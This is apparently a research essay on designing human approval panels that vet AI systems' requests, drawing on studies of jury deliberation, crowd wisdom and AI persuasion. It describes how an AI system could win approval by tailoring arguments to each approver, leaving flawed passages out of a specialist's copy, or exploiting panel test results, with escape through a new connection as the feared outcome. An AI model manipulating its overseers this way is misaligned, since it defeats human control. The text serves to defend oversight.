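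The same team ran both the Asian experiment and its North American replication. No independent team appears to have tried to repeat either, and other results from experimental markets have a poor replication record. *Do Experimental Asset Market Results Replicate?*, by Huber, Holzmeister and colleagues, collected new data from 1,544 participants and reproduced only 3 of 14 effects that the original researchers had reported as significant. The new data did not confirm another effect of who is trading, that markets with more women have smaller bubbles, according to *Thar SHE Blows?*, FORRT's entry in a catalogue of replications. Ethnic mixture wasn't among the topics that Huber and colleagues list, but the poor record of similar experiments is a reason to treat the 58% figure with caution.

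Reduced trust also has a drawback, because the lawyer *should* believe the engineer's warning about the filter. In *Hidden figures*, Peters (2021) cites research in which diverse teams did worse when stereotypes about men and women led members to misjudge one another's competence and give too much weight to the wrong people. Peters argues that in some scientific groups, members do best if they know that the group is diverse but not exactly who differs from whom. The traders were in roughly that position, because they had seen the ethnic mix but couldn't tell who had made each offer.

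*Information elaboration and epistemic effects of diversity* reports that in studies of working teams, differences in education, experience or expertise usually have a small positive association with performance. The average effect of demographic differences is negligible or slightly negative. Most of these studies come from business, where supervisors' performance ratings may be biased against diverse teams.

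### When different opinions converge

Diverse opinions can make people more willing to follow one another. In *Diversity of opinions promotes herding in uncertain crowds*, Navajas, Armand and colleagues (2022) asked students in Buenos Aires to estimate the prices of eight paintings. Groups of five then discussed four of the paintings by video call, with two minutes to agree on each price. Afterwards, everyone estimated all eight prices again in private.

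The groups whose first estimates varied more also converged more after discussion, with a correlation of 0.33 across 114 groups. Extreme guesses tend to be less extreme the second time, which could have produced a false correlation. To avoid this, Navajas and colleagues measured how much each group's first estimates varied on the four paintings it did not discuss, and how much its estimates converged on the four it did.

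This behaviour can be rational. If other people's estimates differ from yours and from one another's, they may rest on independent information, so you have more to learn from them. But that reasoning would mislead approvers who have all read the same document, because their opinions may vary widely even though most of their information comes from the AI system.

The students also became more confident, by about as much for the paintings they had not discussed as for those they had. A panel that feels sure of its decision after a meeting may not have examined the request any better. In a 2009 experiment by Katherine Phillips and colleagues, three members of a fraternity or sorority discussed a murder mystery before a newcomer joined them. Groups were more likely to name the right culprit when the newcomer came from a different house, but they were less confident in their answers and thought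 the discussion had been less effective.

The painting experiment probably overstates how readily approvers would converge. The students knew little about art prices and had no strong reason to hold out. The researchers also excluded 13 groups that failed to agree on every painting, which removed some of the most stubborn people. An engineer who has found a gap in the filter has a much better reason to resist. (The experiment also varied neither background nor cognitive style, since "diversity" here just means the spread of the estimates.)

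Whether the engineer resists may depend on whether another member also disagrees with the majority. In Solomon Asch's line-judging experiments, people who faced a unanimous majority gave its wrong answer about a third of the time. When one other person gave the right answer, they did so only about a quarter as often. Conformity also fell sharply when someone broke with the majority by giving an even worse answer. But it rose again when an ally who had been giving right answers joined the majority. A persuader facing two objectors may therefore need to win over only one of them.

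Sommers put two black jurors on each mixed jury partly because a minority of one is easily silenced. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel found a similar pattern in their 1966 study of real American juries. The side with a majority on the first vote won about nine times in ten, and juries seldom failed to agree unless a sizeable minority had dissented at the start. If colleagues persuaded a lone specialist that often, the unanimous panel of specialists would approve 91% of harmful requests instead of 10%. That is surely too pessimistic, because a jury must keep deliberating until everyone agrees, whereas one refusal can be enough to reject an approval request. The jury figure is more relevant if a company lets the team seeking approval keep asking until the objector gives in.

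### Voting first and talking afterwards

Approvers can avoid much of this pressure by recording their decisions before they confer. Asch's participants conformed far less when they wrote their answers privately. In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard found that people who wrote down their own judgment before hearing the others' were also much less likely to go along with a wrong majority.

Under a unanimity rule, each approver should therefore write down a decision and the reasons before seeing any colleague's signature. Under a majority rule, the first votes are still worth recording, but the binding vote should follow discussion, because an approver who alone sees a flaw needs a chance to convince somebody else.

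It may be better for AI overseers to read one another's reasons before the first votes are announced. In a 1983 study of mock juries, Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington found that some juries began with a vote, after which jurors argued for their chosen verdicts, while others began with the evidence and reviewed it more thoroughly.

The harder decision is whether an approver may withdraw a refusal. If first refusals are final, nobody can talk the engineer out of a correct one, but a misunderstanding can block a safe request. If each of three approvers independently misreads and refuses 10% of safe requests, the panel blocks 27% of them. If discussion cleared up two-thirds of the misreadings, roughly the share of errors that Sommers' jurors corrected, the panel would block about 10%. A reasonable compromise is to let approvers withdraw a refusal only if they state which fact changed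 their mind, and to have somebody outside the meeting check that fact.

A panel that never confers would also miss problems that no member can see alone. *Information elaboration and epistemic effects of diversity* gives the example of a team improving software that reads websites aloud. A visually impaired member describes a difficulty the others have never met, a technical expert works out how a redesign could avoid it, and the rest of the team builds on that idea. Separate written opinions probably wouldn't produce the redesign, because the expert can't start until the visually impaired member has described the difficulty. The engineer and the manager who each know half of the danger behind the firewall are in the same position.

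Approvers might also prepare less carefully if they knew they would never have to explain themselves to one another. The white jurors in Sommers' mixed juries already had more doubts about the defendant's guilt before the discussion, but they knew they would have to discuss the case. A company that collects written votes first should still hold the meeting, and tell its approvers in advance that it will.

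## When each approver can be given a different argument

In most of the calculations so far, the engineer, the manager and the lawyer read the same document. An AI system that works alongside them all week can instead send the engineer a technical note, answer the lawyer's questions about liability in a chat, and show the manager how many days of research have been lost to the delay.

In the earlier table, argument X has a 0.6 chance of persuading a type A approver and a 0.1 chance of persuading a type B, and argument Y has the reverse chances. Z, the best single argument to give both, has a 0.09 chance of persuading an A and a B together. If the persuader can send X to the A and Y to the B, the chance of persuading both rises to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Two A's who hear X also have a 0.36 chance of both consenting, so the company gains nothing by mixing the types.

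The persuader can benefit from using different arguments even if it knows little about the approvers. Suppose it knows that the panel has one approver of each type but not which is which, and it tosses a coin to decide who gets X and who gets Y. Its chance of success is 0.36 if it guesses right and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 if it guesses wrong. The average is 0.185, still twice what the best common argument achieves. Hiding the approvers' profiles from the persuader therefore helps, but making it give every approver the same argument helps more.

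Let a(x) and b(x) be the chances that argument x sways an A and a B. The persuader's best chance of winning both is then

- with one argument for both: the largest value of a(x) × b(x)
- with separate arguments: the largest value of a(x) × the largest value of b(x)

The second is never smaller than the first. If each type is equally vulnerable to the argument that suits it best, the second is also the chance of winning two approvers of the same type. What the persuader gains by tailoring its arguments to a mixed pair is then exactly what the company gains by mixing the pair when everyone reads one argument. Adding the broadly appealing argument W shows the two gains shrinking together:

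| Arguments available | Two A's | A and B, one argument | A and B, separate arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y and Z | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| X, Y, Z and a W that sways each type with chance 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| X, Y, Z and a W that sways each type with chance 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Experiments on tailored messages are indirect evidence about mixed panels, although researchers ran them for other reasons. If a message written for one kind of person works much better than a good message written for everyone, a mixed panel offers some protection when all its members are given the same argument.

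### What personal information added

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of tailoring. Its three experiments, with 76,977 British adults, compared 19 language models on 707 political issues. They used the same 0-to-100 ratings and control-group comparison as the later experiments with debaters.

The researchers tried three ways of using personal information. In the simplest, the model received the participant's initial rating and written explanation of it. In the second, the researchers trained models on earlier conversations, about half of which came with the participant's rating, explanation and nine personal facts, including age, party, political knowledge and trust in AI. In the third, a separate *reward model*, trained to predict which replies would persuade, used all this information to pick the best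 of a dozen or more drafts.

Without personal information, a conversation moved people by 8.5 points, as Hackenburg and colleagues report. Personal information added 0.43 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than one point in any experiment. Other changes mattered much more:

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the listener | 0.43 |
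| Training the model with ten times the computing power (estimated) | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to supply facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Using a reward model to choose replies (openly available models) | 2.32 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

Two of the persuasion strategies they tested also tailor the argument to the listener. One told the model to connect the issue to the listener's moral values, and the other told it to draw out the listener's views before arguing. Both did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, so two more claims were associated with a larger gain than a profile of the listener was.

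Many of the extra claims were wrong. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive conversations, the AI made about 22 claims, and nearly 30% of them (six or seven) were inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim in an average conversation. A panel of specialists would have many errors to catch. But the false claims don't seem to have made the AI more persuasive, since telling a model to invent information did not increase its persuasiveness. A careful persuader could leave them out, as in the patch document.

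### Larger gains, and what they compare

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known figure in favour of tailoring. In the study, 900 people took part in short online debates against another person or GPT-4, and some opponents knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. GPT-4 with this information had 81.2% higher odds of increasing a participant's agreement than a human opponent without it.

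That figure combines the effect of tailoring with the effect of replacing a human by GPT-4, but it is often cited as the gain from tailoring alone, for example in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026). The gain from tailoring is the difference between GPT-4 with the information and GPT-4 without it. The original paper reported that difference as significant (P = 0.04) because of a calculation error. *Author Correction*, published by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues in September 2026, puts the increase in the odds at 48.7%, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (P = 0.07). An increase of 48.7% would turn an even chance into 60%, which is a lot, but the data are also compatible with no gain.

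Other studies compare a message that suits the reader with one that suits somebody else. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write advertisements and political appeals for people with particular personalities or moral values. Of the 33 effects they tested, 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. Extraverts, for instance, preferred an iPhone advertisement written for extraverts. Most of these tests can't show whether the matching message worked better than a good general one.

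Their last experiment did make that comparison, with 297 people whose personalities the researchers had already measured. Those who first saw a tailored advertisement for a weekend in Rome were willing to spend $117 more than those who first saw a general one. For Nike sneakers, the difference was about $5 and could easily be due to chance.

Much of this evidence also comes from asking people how persuasive a message was, and their ratings can be a poor guide to whether it changed their minds. In the experiment with introverted and extraverted versions of GPT-5, Eder and colleagues found that participants rated the AI as more persuasive when it agreed with them but changed their opinions more when it disagreed. Matching the AI's personality to the participant's had no detectable effect on opinion change. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* estimates that matching political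 advertisements to personality would bring an extra 2,490 people in 100,000 above the midpoint of a scale of perceived persuasiveness, but this may not reflect how many would change their minds.

The strongest evidence for tailoring comes from a study by Ben Tappin and colleagues. In 2022 they showed more than 23,000 people video advertisements for two policies, an immigration bill and a universal basic income, and used the results to train a program to predict which advertisement would work best on whom. They then showed more than 5,000 new participants the program's choice, the best advertisement overall or a random one, or put them in a control group. According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, choosing advertisements by a single characteristic of the viewer, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single advertisement.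 Using more characteristics added nothing, and the gain varied considerably between the two policies.

This is very close to the comparison in the table, and it suggests that on at least one issue, different messages worked best for different groups. That is in slight tension with the finding that parties move in parallel, but groups can move in the same direction and still differ in which message moves them furthest.

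### Experiments with small or conditional gains

For *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write short messages on four political issues. Messages tailored to the reader's actual characteristics moved opinions by 4.83 points on average, while the best general message moved them by 6.20. This difference favors the general message, but it could be due to chance. Giving GPT-4 nine characteristics instead of one made no clear difference.

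*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, one on immigration and one on schools. Tailored messages did about as well as a general message. The experiments could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 to 2 points or more, so they don't rule out a gain as small as the 0.43 points in the British study.

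The results from 2026 are similarly mixed. In *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI* (Xi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), 813 people in China discussed genetically modified food with a chatbot based on DeepSeek. Their attitude scores rose by an average of 0.85 points on a seven-point scale. Telling the chatbot only a person's demographics, or only their beliefs about the risks, made no clear difference. Telling it both added 0.19 points (p = 0.031), but this was one of three comparisons and wouldn't be statistically significant after a simple correction for multiple testing. This extra gain was clear only among people who already saw little risk, whereas a persuader facing a panel most needs help with the sceptics.

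In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), tailored appeals raised more in donations than general ones in only one of two studies. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) also describes mixed results in the existing literature, where some experiments favour tailoring but in other large ones it adds little to a strong general prompt.

### Why a small gain is bad news for a mixed panel

If tailoring arguments to each approver adds little persuasive power, a company has less to fear from a system that has studied its approvers. But then a system that must give everyone the same document also loses little persuasive power, and that restriction was supposed to make a mixed panel useful.

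Suppose a common argument persuades a given approver 20% of the time, and tailoring increases that rate by about 5%, as it did for opinion change in the British experiments, to 21%. If approvers decide independently, two of the same type, for whom the system can tailor a single document, both consent 4.4% of the time. A mixed pair that reads a common document both consent 4.0% of the time. If tailoring instead increases the rate by 70%, as in the advertising study, to 34%, the same-type pair both consent 11.6% of the time, while the mixed pair's rate stays at 4.0%. Finding approvers of different types would be well worth the effort if the gain from tailoring were 70%, but hardly worth it if the gain were 5%.

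An AI system's case for a request is probably closer to the first. A short advertisement has room for only one or two themes, so the choice of theme matters, while a document or conversation with twenty claims can cover most of what any reader cares about.

Some messages do seem to work better on some people than on others. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, messages that GPT-4 had tailored to the wrong characteristics moved people by only 3.12 points, half as much as the best general message. On support for NATO, wrongly tailored messages moved people by 0.96 points and correctly tailored ones by 5.62. Wrongly tailored appeals also did worst in both donation studies. So arguments like X and Y, which each work on one type and fail on the other, may well exist. But language models also seem able to write arguments like W, which works about as well on each type as the argument tailored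 to that type.

### Was the tailoring any good?

That conclusion would be wrong if tailoring added little only because the researchers' models did it badly, perhaps because they had poor information about the listener. The British participants had explained their views in their own words, which is more than most persuaders get, and adding characteristics brought no clear gain in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment or in the advertising study. But Argyle and colleagues suggest that information that is harder to obtain might matter more. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes how assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude now store memories about their users and use them in their answers. A system that had handled an approver's questions for a year, and had a record of which requests she had refused and why, would have a kind of information that none of these experiments supplied.

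The models may also have used the personal information poorly. When Argyle and colleagues compared summaries of GPT-4's messages, the tailored and general ones mostly made the same arguments in different words, so the experiment tested wording more than the choice of argument. Matz and colleagues found that when given several personality traits at once, ChatGPT tended to write one sentence for each. Hackenburg and Margetts suspect that GPT-4 may misjudge what particular groups believe, or reduce each group to a stereotype that puts its members off. The British experiments partly answer this objection, because their reward model learned from the results of real conversations and still gained less than a point from personal information. However, it could only choose among drafts that another model had written under the same instructions.

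The 0.43 points may understate the effect of tailoring, because even a model with no personal information could read the participant's replies and respond to them. Some of the 8.5 points may come from this kind of tailoring, in which case 0.43 is only the effect of knowing about the person in advance. Conversation did seem to help in those experiments, where GPT-4.5 moved people 3.6 points more than it did with a written message, but Argyle and colleagues found no such advantage for conversations of six turns. If the benefit comes from responding to each person, a system that talks to every approver separately could tailor its arguments without any profile.

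Current models are much more capable than those in the British study, the newest of which date from spring 2025. They may be better at judging what will convince a particular person, but they are also better at making one argument meant for everyone. Only the difference in persuasiveness between tailored and common arguments matters here, and nobody knows whether it is growing.

An AI system could also present itself to each approver as someone similar. The eight experiments on demographic similarity, which had 6,139 participants according to PoliSciData's *Shared Demographics Don’t Boost Persuasion in Political Conversations*, suggest that matching an approver's age, gender or race would make it little more persuasive. However, the speakers in those experiments were people, and approvers may respond differently to an AI system that claims to be their age.

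The best-supported explanation is still that the same good arguments work on most people. It fits both the small gains from tailoring and the earlier experiments in which opposing parties shifted their views in the same direction. But both kinds of evidence come almost entirely from testing members of the public on questions of opinion, and approvers may differ more in what they know than voters do in what they value.

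### Leaving out what each specialist would check

In the earlier example, an engineer, a manager and a lawyer who can each check only their own field approve 10% of harmful requests when all three read the whole document. Suppose the system instead removes the flawed passage from the copy given to the person who could check it. If the flaw is in the description of the filter, the engineer reads only about liability and research time, and only the manager and the lawyer see that description. Nobody who could spot the flaw sees it, so the panel approves every harmful request.

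An engineer would often ask how the filter works. If she asks half the time, and spots the gap 90% of the times she asks, the panel approves 55% of such requests. This kind of tailoring requires knowing only the approvers' job titles, not their personalities. None of the experiments tested it, because their participants had no separate fields of expertise to work around, so we should take little reassurance from the small average gain from tailoring.

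Warning approvers that the system may be tailoring its messages is unlikely to be enough. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested pop-up warnings on political advertisements matched to personality, and the matched advertisements still had a persuasive advantage. Matz and colleagues likewise found that telling people an AI had written matched advertisements for particular personalities did not clearly reduce the advertisements' appeal. A warning might help the engineer more if it told her that the lawyer's version had a paragraph on the filter, because she would then know what to ask for.

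## Testing and choosing a panel

A person's party, nationality or personality is a poor guide to which arguments will sway them. Expertise is a better guide, but two engineers can still have quite different blind spots. A company could skip these labels and measure reactions directly, by showing every candidate for a panel the same arguments and recording who consents to what. Nobody appears to have published such a test for people who approve AI systems' requests, but the results on correlation, expertise and tailoring suggest how one would work:

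1. Collect requests for which the company knows the right answer, such as old decisions that turned out well or badly, and invented ones with a planted flaw. Have a capable AI system write the most persuasive case it can for approving each. Some of these cases will be sound and others misleading.
2. Give every candidate the same cases, with as much time and access to data as they would have in the job. Each candidate records a decision before talking to anyone.
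3. For each possible panel and each misleading case, estimate the chance that every member consents. The highest of these chances is the panel's weakest point.
4. Discard panels that refuse too many sound requests, and choose the remaining panel whose weakest point is lowest. If some requests would do far more harm than others, multiply each chance by the harm first.
5. Test the chosen panel again with new cases.

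Suppose a company needs two approvers and has four candidates. It gives them ten versions of each of four kinds of misleading case, and ten sound cases. They approve these shares:

| Kind of case | Lawyer | First engineer | Second engineer | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omits a technical gap | 30% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Misstates the company's liability | 10% | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Invents a deadline | 10% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
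| Cites a reassuring but irrelevant test | 60% | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Sound | 90% | 90% | 90% | 40% |

If the two members of a pair decide independently once they have a given kind of case, the six possible pairs compare as follows:

| Pair | Most dangerous case | Both consent to it | Both consent to a sound case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer and first engineer | Irrelevant test | 36% | 81% |
| Lawyer and second engineer | Technical gap | 9% | 81% |
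| Two engineers | Liability | 10% | 81% |
| Lawyer and manager | Irrelevant test | 6% | 36% |
| First engineer and manager | Irrelevant test | 6% | 36% |
| Second engineer and manager | Liability | 5% | 36% |

A reassuring test result sways both the lawyer and the first engineer, so a system that discovers this can mislead the pair more than a third of the time. This is true even though they come from different professions and, apart from the manager, are the hardest to mislead on average. The two engineers are much safer together, although they share a profession. The lawyer and the second engineer are about as safe as the two engineers, and the company should probably pick one of these two pairs. Pairs that include the manager are misled least often in the worst case, but they refuse nearly two-thirds of sound requests.

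The second engineer is the easiest of the four to mislead, approving 32.5% of the misleading cases, but belongs to both of the good pairs. A new member protects a panel by refusing the misleading cases that the other members would approve, and their average approval rate doesn't show whether they will. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, similarly scored 1,233 forecasters by how much each contributed to the group. Weighting people by this score predicted events better than weighting them by their own accuracy.

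### How far to trust the measurements

A candidate whose true approval rate is 30% will approve between one and five cases out of ten about 90% of the time. The difference between 9% and 10% in the table is therefore too small to be meaningful, and even the difference between 36% and 9% could partly be luck.

Correlations are no easier to measure. The standard error of a correlation ρ estimated from n cases is roughly

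(1 − ρ²) ÷ √(n − 1)

With 50 cases and a measured correlation of 0.3, the standard error is 0.13, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.55. If three approvers each consent 20% of the time, the chance that all three consent is then between 1.3% and 9.8% under the beta-binomial model. The standard error formula assumes ratings on a scale. With yes-or-no answers and the same 20% rate of consent, the standard error is nearer 0.16. Halving the error takes four times as many cases, and at an hour per case, 200 cases would take each candidate five working weeks.

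Passing every test is also weak evidence that a panel is hard to persuade. If none of 50 misleading cases persuades every member, the true rate of such failures could still be about 6%. A persuader could succeed more often than that because it doesn't pick its cases at random.

Choosing the panel with the best results makes the problem worse. Twelve candidates can form 220 panels of three, and the best result among them is probably partly luck, so the company needs the second test. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* describes a study with this design, in which researchers selected people who did well on face tests in one session and then measured how accurate teams of them were in a later session.

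Forecasters have a related problem when they decide how much weight to give each expert. In theory, the best weights depend on each expert's accuracy and on how their errors correlate, but Timmermann notes in *Forecast Combinations* that simple combinations that ignore these correlations often do better than ones that try to estimate the ideal weights. In *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, Huang, Broomell and Golman used professional economists' forecasts for the European Central Bank to work out how much data is enough to trust estimated weights over a simple average. It took about 32 past forecasts per person for inflation and usually 48 for unemployment.

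An approval panel probably needs more testing, because a yes or no carries less information than a number and the company cares about rare cases rather than the average. With a realistic amount of testing, a company can hope to find and reject panels with a glaring shared weakness, but it can't rank the others with any confidence.

A panel that holds up against this year's AI system could fail against next year's, because a stronger system may find arguments unlike any in the test. The company can make the test harder by letting the current system see how candidates reacted and try again, but the result still applies only to that system.

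Once approvers learn which test cases were misleading, they will recognise similar ones, and after a year of good recommendations they may read less carefully. The company would therefore have to repeat the test with new cases, preferably mixed in with real requests so that approvers can't tell which are which. It should also keep the results where its AI systems can't read them, since a persuader could use the table above to work out exactly what to show the lawyer and the first engineer.

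### The price of false refusals

Under a unanimity rule, three approvers who each wrongly reject 10% of sound requests together block 27% if their errors are independent, but only 10% if they always reject the same ones. With a correlation of 0.3, the beta-binomial model gives 21%. Ideally, approvers would react alike to sound requests and differently to misleading ones, but choosing people for variety may well make their errors less correlated on both.

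Whether independence is worth the extra refusals depends on what the panel decides. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful, each approver consents to 20% of the harmful ones and 90% of the rest, and a request needs all three approvers' consent. On average, three approvers who always agree let through two harmful requests and block 99 sound ones, while three independent approvers let through 0.08 harmful requests and block 268 sound ones. Independence therefore adds about 88 false refusals for each harmful approval it prevents. That is worthwhile if the harmful request would let a model escape, but not if it would waste a few hours of computing time.

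A company that scored candidates only on resistance would choose the manager. Psychologists who study detection use a measure called d′ (d-prime) that avoids this mistake. For approvers, it would be

d′ = z(share of sound cases approved) − z(share of misleading cases approved)

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who merely becomes more reluctant to approve anything lowers both terms, and in the standard model d′ stays the same. Someone who gets better at telling the two kinds of case apart raises it. The first engineer scores 1.96, the lawyer 1.88 and the second engineer 1.74, while the manager scores only 1.03. The manager is the hardest of the four to mislead and the worst at recognising a misleading case.

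The score describes one person, so it can't replace the search for shared weaknesses, but it is useful for deciding who should be a candidate.

### Accuracy against variety

A company will sometimes have to choose between a better judge who resembles the rest of the panel and a worse one who differs. Lamberson and Page (2012), in *Optimal Forecasting Groups*, worked out the best mix of forecaster types for groups that average their forecasts. In their model, forecasters of the same type are equally accurate, and their errors are more alike than those of forecasters of different types. The most accurate type should be in the majority in a small group, while the type whose members' errors are least alike should dominate a large one.

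This is because, in the formula behind the effective number of judges, each member's accuracy matters less to the average as the group grows, and the overlap between members' errors matters more. Suppose there are two types of judge, both unbiased. For the accurate type, each member's error has a variance of 1 and any two members' errors have a covariance of 0.5. For the less accurate but more varied type, the variance is 1.6 and the covariance is 0.3. The average of three accurate judges has an expected squared error of 0.67, compared with 0.73 for three varied judges. With four judges the errors are equal, and with five the varied type has the lower error, 0.56 compared with 0.60. For very large groups, *The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds* (2015) finds that accuracy and diversity trade off at a constant rate.

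The small size of approval panels favours choosing members for accuracy, as does research on *select crowds*, small groups of the people with the best records. Mannes, Soll and Larrick ranked economists by how well they had forecast in the previous five quarters. According to *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, the average of the ten best was more accurate than the average of everyone, and adding more forecasters made it worse. In simulations and 90 existing data sets, the researchers also found that groups of five knowledgeable judges did well in a wide range of settings. Relying on the single best performer is still risky. In a prediction contest that Goldstein, McAfee and Suri analysed in *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, accuracy fell as the group grew, but *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation* notes that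 including more than one expert still helped.

Soll says the method is meant for cases with 30 or more people to choose from, and few companies will have that many qualified approvers. All these results also concern averages, but under a unanimity rule, one member who reliably catches what the others miss can be worth more than a small loss of average accuracy, as the second engineer was. A sensible approach would be to require a minimum level of discernment from every candidate, then look for people whose mistakes don't overlap.

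A company that does this will probably find the panel annoying. In ongoing research by Soll, Rick Larrick and Bruce Mei, people imagined taking advice from four consultants. Those who saw only the consultants' specialities preferred a varied group, but those who saw only the predictions preferred consultants who agreed. Managers who ask for different perspectives may therefore lose confidence in a panel when its members disagree, and replace whoever keeps refusing.

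### Giving approvers different things to do

A company can ask its existing approvers to examine a request in different ways instead of searching for people who differ. In Keck and Tang's experiments, randomly assigning people to judge by intuition or by analysis made their errors less alike.

Suppose each of three approvers has time to check only a third of a document and catches 90% of the flaws there. The arithmetic is the same as for the specialists. The panel consents to 67% of harmful requests if all three check the same third, but to only 10% if they check different thirds. The company can get this improvement by assigning the thirds, without recruiting anyone.

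Assignments can also differ in method. For the training cluster, one approver could list the evidence they want to see, then open the document and look for what is missing. Another could check the figures against the raw data. The third could assume that a model has escaped through the new connection and work out how it happened. If the company rotates these assignments at random and keeps them secret, the AI system can't know which approver to steer away from the paragraph on the filter.

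Assigning overseers a method doesn't give them the knowledge to apply it. A lawyer assigned to check the filter still doesn't understand firewalls, so this approach works best for checks that any careful person can do. No experiment appears to have tested assigned methods against an AI system that wants approval. But the approach costs the company little money, and the company can measure its effect with the same cases it uses to choose the panel.

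### Warning and training approvers

The other option is to make every approver harder to mislead. Its advantage over variety is that it doesn't depend on everyone reading the same document. If a warning protects the lawyer and the engineer separately, it should still protect them when each receives a different argument.

Several experiments in 2026 tested warnings and short courses in *AI literacy*, or knowledge of how AI systems work and where they mislead. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two, with 3,208 Americans in total. Before talking to a model that usually argued against their view, some participants read a few sentences warning that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. This warning reduced the change in their opinions by 48.1% (95% confidence interval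 36.8% to 59.5%). In the second experiment, also telling people which side the model would take made no clear difference.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found an effect of about the same size among 1,500 British adults, who discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for it:

| What participants saw | Change in support, 0-to-100 scale |
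|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| A label identifying the chatbot as AI | 13.1 points |
| The label and the chatbot's instructions to persuade them | 6.3 points |

The label alone probably did nothing because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. Warnings may therefore help less on an approval panel, where people already know that the document is meant to win their approval. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier research in which disclosure added little when the intent to persuade was obvious, and they note that its effect may fade as people get used to it. An approver who reads the same warning on forty requests a week will soon stop noticing it.

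Neither experiment can show whether people became more discerning, because the questions were political. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, the warning lowered trust in generative AI by only 0.8 points out of 100, which was not a significant drop. That is mildly encouraging, but the experiments did not test whether people rejected accurate or beneficial persuasion. If the warning halves the effect of every argument, it will cause false refusals. An approver who starts at 40 and needs to reach 50 would consent after a sound argument worth 12 points, but not if a warning reduced its effect to 6.

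Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *Train Yourself as an LLM*. They had 274 Americans either watch a video about the history of AI or spend about fifteen minutes on a tutorial in which they played a language model in training. Everyone then talked to an AI agent that tried to get something from them.

| What the agent wanted | Persuaded after the video | Persuaded after the tutorial |
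|---|---|---|
| A donation to Save the Children | 75.9% | 69.2% |
| Money for no particular cause | 32.4% | 26.2% |
| A booking at a featured hotel | 60.0% | 44.7% |
| All three combined | 59.4% | 48.2% |

The tutorial reduced persuasion overall (p = 0.045), though not significantly in any one scenario. It lowered donations to the charity by 6.7 percentage points and payments to the manipulative agent by 6.2 points. If we treat the charity's request as sound and the other agent's as misleading, d′ was 1.16 after the video and 1.14 after the tutorial, so the tutorial made people more reluctant to pay without making them better at telling the two apart. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial seems to build general resistance. They also see signs of discernment, because those who paid gave more to the charity and less to the manipulative agent after the tutorial. But only 11 people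 in each group paid the manipulative agent, and the money wasn't real.

The timing of a warning may matter too. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes used manipulative tactics, such as flattery or favouring a brand. Without help, people followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. A separate program that warned them as each tactic appeared reduced this to 53.7%, while briefing them beforehand did not reduce it significantly. Requiring a written response to each warning didn't clearly help either. With only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed smaller benefits.

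Being suspicious turned out to be different from being hard to sway. Four in five of Poonsiriwong and colleagues' participants never flagged a manipulative message, and the group that resisted best flagged no more than the others. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), detailed labels changed what people thought of a flattering AI system without making them less susceptible to its advice. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people who rated their own expertise higher were swayed less by AI advice, even though they trusted the AI's moral judgment more. A company therefore can't test whether its training works by asking approvers if they feel warier.

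In some settings, training can help people judge information better. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) applies an idea William McGuire proposed in 1961, that exposing people to weakened arguments helps them resist stronger ones, much as a vaccine does. It cites a 2010 meta-analysis in which the protection extended to arguments the training had not covered. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite another meta-analysis, of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, in which such training made people better at judging information without making them distrust everything. But most of this evidence concerns fixed messages such as social media posts. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also describe five studies in which people learned to recognise emotional manipulation but became better at telling true from false only when the researchers also reminded them to think about accuracy.

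Training for approvers should therefore include both sound and misleading cases, with feedback on each, so that refusing everything is never the best strategy. The company can then test the approvers on new cases of both kinds, and keep the training only if their approval of misleading cases falls clearly more than their approval of sound ones.
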